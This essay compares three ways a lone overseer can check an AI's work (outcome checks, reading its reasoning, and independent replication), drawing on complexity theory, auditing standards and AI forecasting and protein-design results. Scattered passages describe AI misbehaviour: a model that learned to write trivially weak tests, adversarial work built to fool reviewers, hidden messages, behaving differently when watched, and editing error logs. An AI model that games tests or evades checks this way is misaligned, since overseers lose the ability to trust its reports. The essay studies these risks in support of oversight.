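# Checking an AI's work alone: by its results, by its reasoning, or by reproducing it

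## What are the three ways for one person to check an AI's work?

AI systems write software, analyse data and prove theorems, and in many settings one person, the overseer, has to decide whether to accept the work. The overseer can check it in three ways. The first is to test or use the result and watch what happens. The second is to read the argument for the result or the record of how the AI reached it. The third is to have another producer do the work again independently. These methods rest on different evidence, and the same work can be easy to check by one method and very hard by another. The verification asymmetry, the difference in effort between producing work and checking it, therefore depends on the method as well as the task.

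### The overseer's judgement as a ceiling

Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014), an essay on how to build capable AI systems that stay safe, gives an early description of the overseer's position. Christiano imagines a human, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead picks actions for their consequences. In chess, it plays the moves that win, while Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good.

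Arthur therefore acts only on what looks good to both of them, so the weaker judge limits the quality of his moves. If Arthur finds a brilliant move that Hugh takes for a blunder, Arthur does not play it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method on a similar idea: an overseer scores each step by how useful it seems for the future, without using its observed consequences. They accept the same limit and give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought it was a mistake, and an AI trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it.

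The opposite error is more worrying. Hugh may rate a bad action highly because he does not understand it, and Christiano concedes that an agent that maximises approval might find and take such actions. He was less worried about carelessness, because he expected superficial ratings to produce a half-hearted agent rather than a malicious one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about AI systems that do safety research, they argue that training on human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect these systems to make mistakes very unlike human ones, and some arguments that no human can follow. Their concern is about tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, so it applies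 less where experts reliably agree on what counts as a correct answer.

How the overseer grades also matters, as Christiano shows with an example. Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. Hugh could instead mark down the risk itself, or make the penalty for a collapse much larger than the penalty for too much caution. If a collapse earns 0, a safe crossing 1 and staying put 0.995, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but Arthur stays put. An overseer who accepts or rejects finished work faces a similar problem, since accepting bad work and rejecting good work rarely do equal harm. Where accepting bad work does more harm, the key measure is a check's false pass rate, the share of bad work that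 it accepts.

### What "alone" takes away

Hugh rates actions only hypothetically, so Christiano can give him very long periods of thought, powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. A real person checking an AI's work alone has a few hours, no panel to outvote a mistake, and no second expert to ask whether a step looks odd.

The job is no smaller when one person does it alone. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a person approving an agent's work must judge each decision point as an expert in the task would, anticipate unintended outcomes, follow a plan of many steps, and keep track of what the agent has done and is doing. Governance frameworks require overseers to understand and interpret what the system produces, but the paper finds that they barely address whether people can manage this at each decision. People who are mentally overloaded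 tend to rely on quick rules of thumb.

An overseer can also approve or reject work without checking it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) points out that a person who understands nothing about an output can still satisfy a rule that requires only approval or rejection. Several coding agents ask a human to allow or deny a command when the human cannot realistically assess its consequences in the time available. The paper does not object to short answers as such, since a one-word approval can follow real deliberation if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it.

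An overseer is "alone" when they have no colleague whose judgement they can rely on. They can still have another AI redo the work, or redo it themselves. The three methods are partial substitutes for what Hugh has in the thought experiment. Using a result and waiting gives the overseer some hindsight, reading the AI's reasoning takes the place of long thought, and whoever reproduces the work does a job that Hugh could give to an assistant.

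### Who produces the evidence

The clearest way to tell the methods apart is to ask where the evidence comes from.

In an outcome check, the overseer tests or uses the AI's result and observes what happens. The evidence can come from customers, instruments, the behaviour of a running program or plain arithmetic, as long as it does not depend on the AI's account of its own work.

Inspection uses material from the AI being judged. The overseer reads the argument for the result or the work record, which is the log of what the AI did on the task. The log includes the AI's calls to other software and any written reasoning, such as its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer.

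In replication, a second producer does the task again without relying on the first attempt. The overseer then compares the two results.

Other writers use two categories. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* contrasts machine-learning systems evaluated by outcomes with those evaluated by process, and favours process because a system can game an outcome measure. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating whatever produced it. For example, one can judge a textbook on string theory by reading it and trying to follow its claims, or by asking about the professors' reputation and the peer review. Inspection, as defined above, belongs to both categories, because an argument is part of the output and a work record shows the process. Replication fits neither category well, because it supplies another output for comparison.

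Carlsmith's examples also show that how far to trust an inspection depends on what the overseer already knows about the abilities and aims of the AI that wrote the material. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob could hardly have invented such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager's code review may catch an employee's innocent bugs but miss the ones the employee hid on purpose.

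### A factoring claim and a data pipeline

Suppose an AI reports that 8051 = 83 × 97. The overseer can do an outcome check by multiplying the factors: 83 × 100 is 8300, and subtracting 83 × 3 = 249 leaves 8051. This takes seconds and confirms the claim even if the AI guessed the factors or misdescribed how it found them. The two factors are a witness, a piece of evidence that makes a claim quick to confirm.

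For inspection, the overseer reads the log of the search. If the AI tried the prime numbers in order, the log lists 22 failed divisions, by the primes from 2 to 79, and then a success at 83. The overseer can see that the search looks orderly and ends in the right place, but an AI could write such a log without doing the divisions. Recomputing the last line is an outcome check, not inspection. Unlike the multiplication, the log does bear on whether 83 is the smallest factor of 8051 apart from 1.

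For replication, the overseer gives another producer the number 8051 without the factors. That producer might notice that 8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. The agreement is persuasive because two producers using different methods are unlikely to reach the same wrong pair. If the second producer reported that 8051 is prime, the overseer would know that someone had made a mistake, but not who. Here replication takes far more work than multiplying the factors and adds nothing to that check.

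Most work is done without anyone watching. For example, an AI that maintains a data pipeline, a chain of programs that collects raw records, cleans them and passes them on, might change the pipeline and report that the change cuts errors from 4% of records to 3%. That report contains four claims: that the old rate was 4%, that the new one is 3%, that both figures count the same kind of error in the same kind of record, and that the change caused the drop.

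To check the outcome here, the overseer runs the changed pipeline on fresh records and counts the errors. In 1,000 records, the overseer should find about 30 errors instead of 40, but chance could produce or hide a gap that small. Someone also has to know the correct value of each record for the errors to be counted.

Inspection means reading the altered code and the work record. It may catch problems that the count would miss. For example, if a new line of code silently discards the hardest records, the error rate among the remaining records falls to 3%, and the pipeline passes the outcome check while doing its job worse. But reading will not reveal a step that the AI left out of the record.

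The overseer has to choose between two kinds of replication. A second producer could measure both versions of the pipeline's error rates from scratch, which tests the AI's figures. Or it could start from the old version and try to reduce errors in its own way. Success would show that a one-point improvement is possible, but it would reveal little about the change the overseer has to accept or reject.

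### Borderline cases

Software tests are small outcome checks. A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected output, so the evidence comes from the program's behaviour, but only on the cases the test writer included. If the AI wrote the tests, some of the evidence comes from the AI. Farquhar and colleagues trained a model that learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that poor code could pass them. If the AI ran the tests and the overseer only reads its message that they passed, the overseer has done an inspection.

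Rerunning the AI's own code is a weak form of replication. It exposes an invented figure, a copying mistake or a result that depends on one machine's settings, but it repeats any flaw in the code's logic. Giving the task to a fresh copy of the same model is better, since the copy may approach it differently, but the two are still prone to correlated errors, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Bowkis and colleagues explain that AI agents that share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training processes may produce more closely correlated work than separate human researchers would.

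A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Using one is a form of inspection, because the program checks an argument that the AI supplied. A second AI that reads the first one's log and gives an opinion is also inspecting the work. However capable it is, it hasn't replicated the work, because it started from what the first AI wrote.

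### The same distinctions in auditing

Financial auditors also judge work that another party produced and wants them to accept, and their standards already define these procedures separately. The current American standard is *AS 1105*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. The international standard is ISA 500, which Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) publishes in a national edition, *ISA (UK) 500* (2020). The two standards define the main procedures in nearly the same words.

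| Audit procedure | What the auditor does | Nearest equivalent for an AI's work |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examines records, or physically examines an asset | Inspection for records; an outcome check for the asset |
| Observation | Watches others carry out a process | Inspection, by watching the AI as it works |
| Inquiry | Puts questions to knowledgeable people | Inspection, by asking the AI to explain itself |
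| Recalculation | Checks the mathematical accuracy of records | Weak replication, by rerunning the AI's own code |
| Reperformance | Independently carries out a procedure that the company's staff first performed | Replication |

The PCAOB also ranks evidence by reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone, and evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. Auditors can never conclude that a control works just by asking the company's own staff. Observation is limited because people may carry out a process differently when they are watched, and so may AI systems. Auditors also can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type, which suggests that an overseer who doubts an AI's explanation gains little by requesting a longer one.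 The FRC adds that consistent evidence from different sources, or of different kinds, ordinarily gives more assurance than the items do separately.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is revising the international auditing rules. IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would update the definition of audit evidence for digital records and strengthen the requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. The board is taking comments until December 15, 2026, and IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets the fourth quarter of 2027 for the final standards.

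Independent evidence is not always enough in this scheme, because the PCAOB requires evidence to be relevant as well as reliable. It treats the claim that recorded transactions occurred as separate from the claim that the accounts include every transaction they should. An overseer of the pipeline needs to make the same distinction. Counting errors in fresh output provides evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's account, but it doesn't show whether records have gone missing. To find that out, the overseer has to compare the number of records going in with the number coming out.

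## When is checking work cheaper than doing it?

To compare tasks, we can express the verification asymmetry as the ratio of the effort needed to check a piece of work to a stated level of confidence to the effort needed to produce it. When the ratio is below 1, checking takes less effort than doing the work. The definition includes the level of confidence because a thorough check can take far more effort than a rough check of the same work.

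Multiplying two 900-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes 900 × 900 = 810,000 single-digit multiplications. Checking the answer by comparing remainders after division by 9 takes little more than adding up the digits of the two numbers and the answer, about 3,600 digits in all. If each digit counts as one step, the check takes roughly 1/225 as many steps as the multiplication. But if wrong answers were random, one in nine would pass. Adding a second comparison, with 11 in place of 9, doubles the work of checking and lets through only one random wrong answer in 99. An overseer who wants more assurance can multiply the numbers again, which takes as many steps as the original multiplication.

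The ratio of checking effort to production effort also depends on whose production effort is counted. An overseer who wants to know whether delegating saves time should compare the time it takes to check the work with the time it would take to do it themselves. If checking is compared with the AI's effort instead, the ratio gets worse whenever the AI needs less effort and human reading gets no faster. OpenAI released 712 mathematical papers on October 6, 2026, and one person could probably spend years reading them. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who shares the blog Computational Complexity with Bill Gasarch, mentions complaints about how badly the papers were written in his post *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026).

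### Witnesses and the class NP

The idea that checking is easier than doing owes much to the question in computer science of whether P equals NP. A yes-or-no problem is in P if some algorithm always decides it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if every yes answer has a short witness that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and the algorithm rejects every proposed witness when the answer is no.

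Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates NP with the travelling salesman problem, in which the task is to decide whether a round trip through a list of places can stay within a given distance. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. Anyone with the map data can confirm this by checking that the route visits every place once and adding up 24,978 distances. Finding good routes took far longer. According to the University of Waterloo's project log, *SW24978*, the researchers used 465,529 seconds of computing time, or more than five days, to produce the tours they merged into a slightly longer route in 2001.

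Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same or, as Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) informally puts it, whether everything efficiently verifiable is also efficiently computable. Most researchers think not, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 Anthropic released a Lean-verified proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this does not settle P versus NP, which he considers still far out of reach. A day later another complexity theorist, Scott Aaronson, wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he now feels a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off.

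An overseer will learn little about a particular task from finding out whether P = NP. NP contains only problems whose yes answers can be checked quickly. A proof that P ≠ NP would show that some of these problems are hard to solve, but not that reviewing a legal strategy or a research plan is easier than writing one.

### Wei's examples and "verifier's law"

Jason Wei's July 2025 blog post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives examples where checking work is faster than doing it, about as fast, or slower. A sudoku can take a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Some data-processing programs also take about as long to check as to write, because someone else's code can be slow to follow. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli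 takes a moment, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

Some of this spread comes from the method of checking. Wei counts a website like Instagram as an easy case, because engineers need years to write it and any layperson can quickly see whether it works. A layperson who checks by using the site would notice that photos fail to upload, but probably not that private messages are leaking. Looking for the leak in the code would require the same slow reading as the data-processing program.

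Preparation can reduce the effort of checking work relative to doing it. An answer key makes checking a competition problem trivial, and a good set of tests does the same for many coding problems, but somebody has to write the key or the tests first. If a test set takes ten hours to write and six minutes to run, checking a single submission takes 10.1 hours, while checking 100 takes an average of 0.2 hours each. Preparation therefore helps little with a one-off job. Alperen Keles, a blogger whom Wei recommends, adds that a machine checks only the facts that a person chose to state, and that two people would be unlikely to write the same tests for the same system.

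Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons has all five properties, and Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly proposes and scores solutions, worked on problems of this kind. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem with these properties within a few years.

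Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The benchmarks researchers watched were therefore mostly easy to check from the start, and AI's success on them is little evidence about tasks that are hard to check. Later progress in mathematics fits his prediction better. In 2022, Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs, and he admits he failed to imagine AI models finding the proofs themselves within five years. If the law is roughly right, it's awkward for an overseer, because AI will improve fastest on the work that was already easiest to check.

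### "Here is a flaw" and "there is no flaw"

Helsgaun's route quickly showed that a tour of 855,597 units exists, but ruling out a shorter one took much longer. By June 2003 the researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so a better route could save at most 69 units, less than a hundredth of one percent. Closing that gap took until May 2004, and University of Waterloo's *Optimal Tour of Sweden* describes the result as the largest travelling salesman problem solved up to then. According to the log, the whole solution took 84.8 years of processor time, more than 5,000 times as long as finding the tour had taken in 2001 on a slower processor.

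One example is enough to prove that a shorter route exists, but the claim that none exists covers every possible route. The same difference applies when an overseer looks for flaws. Finding one customer record that a data pipeline wrongly deletes proves that the pipeline has a fault, but no single record can prove that it has none. Similarly, an overseer can't easily confirm by reading a plan that it contains no hidden message, even if there isn't one.

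The Jacobian conjecture shows how valuable a witness can be. It concerns polynomial functions and their Jacobian determinant, which measures how a function stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial function reverses the original. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in three dimensions. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, writes out the function and shows that it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no function can reverse it.

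A reader can check this by hand. The third coordinate of the function is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which is 0 at the first point and 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 at the second, and the other two coordinates take a few more lines. The whole function fits in a social media post (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a machine-checked confirmation dated July 20, the day of the announcement. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg told a reporter that one counterexample is a much smaller feat than a proof of the conjecture would have been, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The counterexample leaves the two-dimensional case open.

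But the counterexample also depends on a claim about every point, that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Cook calls showing this a tedious but simple calculus exercise, because the algebra covers all the points at once. It takes even less work to become confident of the claim using the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, which limits how often a polynomial can be zero without being zero everywhere. Here the polynomial is the determinant plus 2, which has degree at most 14. If it were not zero everywhere, and someone picked each coordinate at random from 1,400 different whole numbers, the chance of getting zero would be at most 14/1,400, or 1%. The chance of getting zero at three independently picked points would be at most one in a million.

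A "for all" claim can be easy to check if the cases share enough structure. Fortnow gives an example where researchers have not found such structure. To prove P ≠ NP, someone has to rule out every possible fast algorithm, including strange ones that do no searching. A commenter on Computational Complexity objects that Turing's theorem about halting programs also rules out infinitely many algorithms, and its proof is simple. Both are right about their own examples. The number of cases matters less than whether one argument can cover them, and nobody has such an argument for most code and most plans.

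### The Wentworth–Christiano dispute

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the general claim that verification is easier than generation. He argued that people who believe it are often thinking of NP, which includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the claim amounts to saying that checking is easier where checking is easy. His counterexample was programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. Writing one is easy, since a single line that prints a word will do, but no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

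The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets writing one halting program against the impossible task of checking every program that anyone could submit. The one-line program is as easy to check as it is to write. Christiano, whose essay on approval introduced Hugh and Arthur, made a related objection with a pile of sand. If the task is to make a pile more than 6 inches tall, a 12-inch pile is easy to make and easy to check. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments, but the overseer can ask for a taller one. Likewise, the overseer can send back a program whose halting depends on a deep question of mathematics and ask for one that obviously halts.

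The example of a number with exactly two prime factors supports Wentworth's case better than halting does. Multiplying 83 by 97 takes a moment, but someone given only 8051 has to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, and that can be infeasible for numbers hundreds of digits long. If the producer also supplies the factors, checking is easy, because testing whether a number is prime is quick. An honest producer has every reason to supply them. A producer who wants to pass off bad work may have no such evidence to give, or may look for work that seems clear but isn't.

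Wentworth worried mainly about this kind of adversary. He doubted that sending unclear work back would help, because an adversary searches for cases that pass the test and also fool the person. In the multiplication example, an answer that is 99 too high always passes both remainder checks, even if a random error rarely would. He also argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If reviewers faced a death sentence for missing an error, almost no one would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that with the same penalty for making an error, no one would be competent to write papers either. He thought a meaningful chance of catching fraud was enough for delegating work to AI.

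They disagreed less about software. Christiano agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, since an attacker can hide a single flaw and the defender has to look everywhere. But a correct claim that a flaw exists is usually easy to confirm. If Alice reports a vulnerability and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can demonstrate it by attacking the system. He therefore expected other AI systems to help the overseer by pointing out flaws, an approach that has since led to research on AI-written critiques. Another participant objected that finding and fixing one flaw after another never establishes that none are left.

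Wentworth also replied that if some flaws were so obscure that people could not recognise them even when someone pointed them out, people would mostly not notice them, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano answered that difficulty comes in degrees, so researchers can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to recognise, and can try to create such flaws on purpose. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had explained them.

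Christiano has the better argument about confirming flaws, at least where a flaw can be demonstrated. Sending back unclear work also makes sense when the overseer can tell that it is unclear, though some good work that is hard to follow will be lost. But neither reply justifies accepting work because nobody has found a flaw in it. That depends on how likely the searchers were to find a flaw if there was one. Christiano's suggestion of creating flaws on purpose could measure this, but only for the kinds of flaws people think to create. Wentworth's general point also holds, because how easily someone can check work depends on the task and on who produced the work.

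Both sides also appeal to ordinary delegation. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (writing as johnswentworth, 2023) warned against delegating intellectual work that you could not do yourself. The commenter Jonathan Paulson objected that most office jobs consist of such work, and that delegating it succeeds because it is often easier to be confident that a job was done well than to do it. Wentworth replied that usually the client could have done the job, wants a standard product, or only needs to keep up appearances. Where delegation does succeed, he gave more credit to experts who notice each other's mistakes, as doctors do when placebos fool patients.

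Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, listed products that were hard to build but whose success a non-expert could see, such as the Apollo 11 landing. They added that Louis XV could not have rewarded anyone for a smallpox vaccine on that basis, because his age had no standard method of judging whether a medicine worked. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic business, hired someone to write an app for tracking customers. He could see that the app was slow and buggy, but that didn't help him pick a better developer. An overseer working alone is often closer to the uncle's position, with nobody else's expertise to draw on.

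### What a pass is worth

Even a cheap check may not tell the overseer much. Suppose that a share g of the work is good, and that a check passes good work at a rate a and bad work at a rate b, so b is the false pass rate. The probability that work is good, given that it passed, is

P(good | pass) = ga / (ga + (1 − g)b).

A check with a = 0.95 and b = 0.05 passes 95% of good work and 5% of bad work. If half of 2,000 pieces are good, it passes 950 good ones and 50 bad ones, so a piece that passes has a 95% chance of being good. If only 5% are good, the same check passes 95 of the 100 good pieces and 95 of the 1,900 bad ones, so a piece that passes has only a 50% chance of being good.

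The formula is simpler in odds. Before the check, the odds that the work is good are g to 1 − g, and a pass multiplies them by a/b, which is 19 here. If the odds start at 1 to 19, one pass raises them to 1 to 1, or 50%. For one pass to raise them to 95% instead, a/b would have to be 361, which means cutting the false pass rate from 5% to about 0.26%. Passing more of the good work hardly helps, since a can rise only from 0.95 to 1.

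A stricter check that sends back anything unclear can therefore be worthwhile. If it passes only half the good work but just 0.5% of the bad, a/b is 100, and at g = 0.05, work that passes has an 84% chance of being good. However, the other half of the good work goes back for another attempt. Sending work back is also risky if the AI resubmits the same bad work with small changes. If each submission had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 14 passed would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%.

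All this assumes the overseer knows g and b. Usually they have to estimate both, and both estimates can be wrong at the same time, because on unfamiliar, difficult work an AI is likely to make more mistakes and the overseer is likely to miss more of them.

### What drives the cost of each method

Checking becomes more burdensome for different reasons under each method. With an outcome check, the overseer may have to wait, as with the diet, and someone may come to harm before the result is clear. Inspection takes more work when the material is longer or harder to follow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed OpenAI's 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, was correct but found it very hard to learn anything from it.

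Replicating work takes about as much effort as doing it the first time, or less if the overseer only makes spot checks. For work with a single correct answer, the ratio of checking effort to production effort is therefore at most about 1, provided that the second producer is reliable and needs no more effort than the first. This limit does not hold for open-ended work. A second producer asked for a number with two prime factors would supply a different number, and the overseer would learn nothing about the first number.

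| Method | What drives the cost | Low-cost example | High-cost example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | Waiting for results, and possible harm in the meantime | Adding up the length of a route | Testing a diet on a population |
| Inspection | Length and difficulty of the argument or work record | A one-line program without loops | A 166-page proof |
| Replication | Cost of producing the work again | Adding two short numbers again | Repeating 84.8 years of computing |

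## What can be learned by using the result and watching what happens?

An outcome check does not require the overseer to understand how the AI did the work, which is its main attraction when the AI works better than any person can. An overseer who judges the Go program AlphaGo by the games it wins will accept Move 37 without understanding it. Hurricane forecasters already judge an AI this way. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry calls AI weather models a "black box" because forecasters don't know why the models get a storm right or wrong. He still considers Google DeepMind's model the best that forecasters have ever had, because of its record.

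The overseer needs to know what the work is for and to set up the check so that bad work is unlikely to pass by luck or cheating.

### Setting up an outcome check

The overseer starts by naming the effect that would count as success. In the data pipeline example, errors reportedly fell from 4% of records to 3%. If those records feed a billing system, success might mean that fewer customers get a wrong bill. "Cleaner data" would be too vague, because almost any result could count as cleaner.

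Next the overseer needs a measure that the AI cannot alter. The overseer can compare the output with the original invoices, kept where the AI can read them but not change them. The pipeline's error log is a poor choice if the AI can edit it or change what counts as an error.

Before seeing any results, the overseer should decide how many cases to examine and how long to wait. Suppose the change did nothing, and the overseer looks at the figures five times as they come in, stopping as soon as a standard test finds a difference at the 5% level. The chance of a false alarm is then about 14% instead of 5%.

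Finally, the overseer compares what happened with what would have happened without the AI's work. Errors might have fallen anyway because that month's records were simpler. Running the old and new versions on the same records rules this out. Similarly, one win after Move 37 is weak evidence that the move was good, since the Go program might have won without it. Playing the position out many times, with the move and with the best alternative, would give much stronger evidence.

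### How many cases are enough?

Confirming a drop from 4% to 3% takes a lot of records. If each version runs on its own group of records, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of finding a difference, in either direction, when there is none. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. With p₁ = 0.04 and p₂ = 0.03, n is 7.84 × 0.0675 / 0.0001, or about 5,300. With only 1,000 records in each group, the overseer would have about a 23% chance of detecting a real drop. Smaller improvements are much harder to confirm: telling 4% from 3.5% takes more than 22,000 records per group.

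Looking up the correct values of 10,600 records at 30 seconds each would take 88 hours, which one person may not have. Running both versions on the same records also reduces this work, because the overseer only has to look up the records on which the versions disagree. If the change fixes 2% of records and breaks 1%, about 2,350 records are enough for the same 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The versions would disagree on about 70 of them, which would take 35 minutes to look up. The overseer would learn that the new version is better, but not its error rate, which could be 3% or 13%.

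Rare harms require a different calculation because the overseer hopes to see none. If each use causes harm with probability p, the chance of n uses in a row without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so the overseer needs about that many uses without harm to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p. Showing that a harm is rarer than 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 uses, and rarer than 1 in a million about 3 million. At 1,000 uses a day, the first would take three days and the second more than eight years.

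A short run of clean trials is weak evidence that a program does no rare harm. If bad programs do harm once in 1,000 uses, and the overseer accepts any program after 100 clean trials, about 90% of the bad programs will pass. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, they resemble real use, and the overseer notices every harm. An overseer who notices only half the harms needs twice as many trials to catch the same share of bad programs.

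### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting suits outcome checks unusually well. A forecast cannot move the storm, satellites and aircraft track the storm whatever the AI predicted, and the overseer never has to wait more than a few days. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, describe how the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) scores its forecasts. Every six hours its forecasters predict where a storm will be at eight points between 12 and 120 hours ahead. After the season, the center compares these predictions with its best reconstruction of each storm's path. Because some seasons are easier to predict than others, it also calculates a skill score:

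skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b.

Here e_f is the forecast's average error and e_b is the average error of a simple baseline model. The baseline extrapolates from the storm's motion and past storms, using no data on the current state of the atmosphere. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the official 12-hour forecasts missed by 20 nautical miles on average and had a skill of 52%, which implies that the baseline missed by about 42 nautical miles.

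DeepMind's model did slightly better than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead that season, the first in which the NHC used AI models. Its lead has since grown. According to Lowry's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, 2026), its errors in predicting storms' paths up to September 6, 2026 were as much as 30% smaller than the NHC's at five days. Since the NHC's forecasters can use the model's output, this does not compare AI with people working unaided. The gain over earlier models is clearer. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* cites a paper in Nature, which found that the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes this as an extra day of warning.

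The NHC issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, but these amount to fewer than 240 independent tests, because the season had only 13 tropical storms and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors. Wallace Hogsett, the NHC's science and operations officer, says in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) that performance over a whole season matters more than in one storm. Cangialosi and colleagues likewise warn that their baseline is probably less useful for judging forecasts of a single storm.

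An AI that does well on one measure may do badly on another. In 2025 an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storms' paths well, but Local 10 reports that its forecasts of their strength were worse than a simple climate average. An overseer who scored only the paths would have missed this. Average error also doesn't measure how much a forecast changes from one update to the next. For Hurricane Lowell in September 2026, DeepMind's model had smaller errors than the National Hurricane Center (NHC), but its forecasts changed far more between updates. The NHC accepts somewhat larger errors to make its forecasts steadier, because people use them to decide whether to evacuate.

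### Protein designs

Proteins take longer to check, because someone has to make each one and test it in a laboratory. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described tests of small proteins based on designs by its GPT-6.2 model. OpenAI wanted each protein to attach to one of five target molecules. OpenAI's research partner Onava tested 322 of the proteins, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026).

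An 11% success rate can be useful if testing identifies the successes. At that rate, an overseer who tests 27 designs has a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds. But success rates varied widely between targets. Eighteen designs bound to IL-17A, a protein involved in inflammation, and only one bound to TrkA. If Onava tested the same number of designs for each target, about 64, the overseer would need to test roughly 190 to have the same chance with TrkA.

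Comparing GPT-6.2 with the alternatives is harder. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported higher success rates, but Infobae notes that these rates depend on how strictly researchers filter designs before the test and on what they count as binding. Specialised models also supplied the sequences of chemical building blocks for GPT-6.2's shapes and helped select the candidates, so the result is evidence about the whole procedure, not about GPT-6.2 alone. These limits matter to an overseer deciding which model to use next time, though not to one who only wants a protein that binds.

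Binding is also only an early sign that a protein might work as a drug. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI*, points out that a protein can bind to its target without changing the target's activity. Before treating a protein as a possible drug, researchers would have to learn how selectively it binds, whether it is stable and what biological effects it has. Each of those questions needs its own outcome check, and the later ones take longer.

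### Code that passes its tests

Software looks like an easier case because tests often run in seconds. Two studies by METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined whether code that passes its tests is good enough to merge into the project's shared code.

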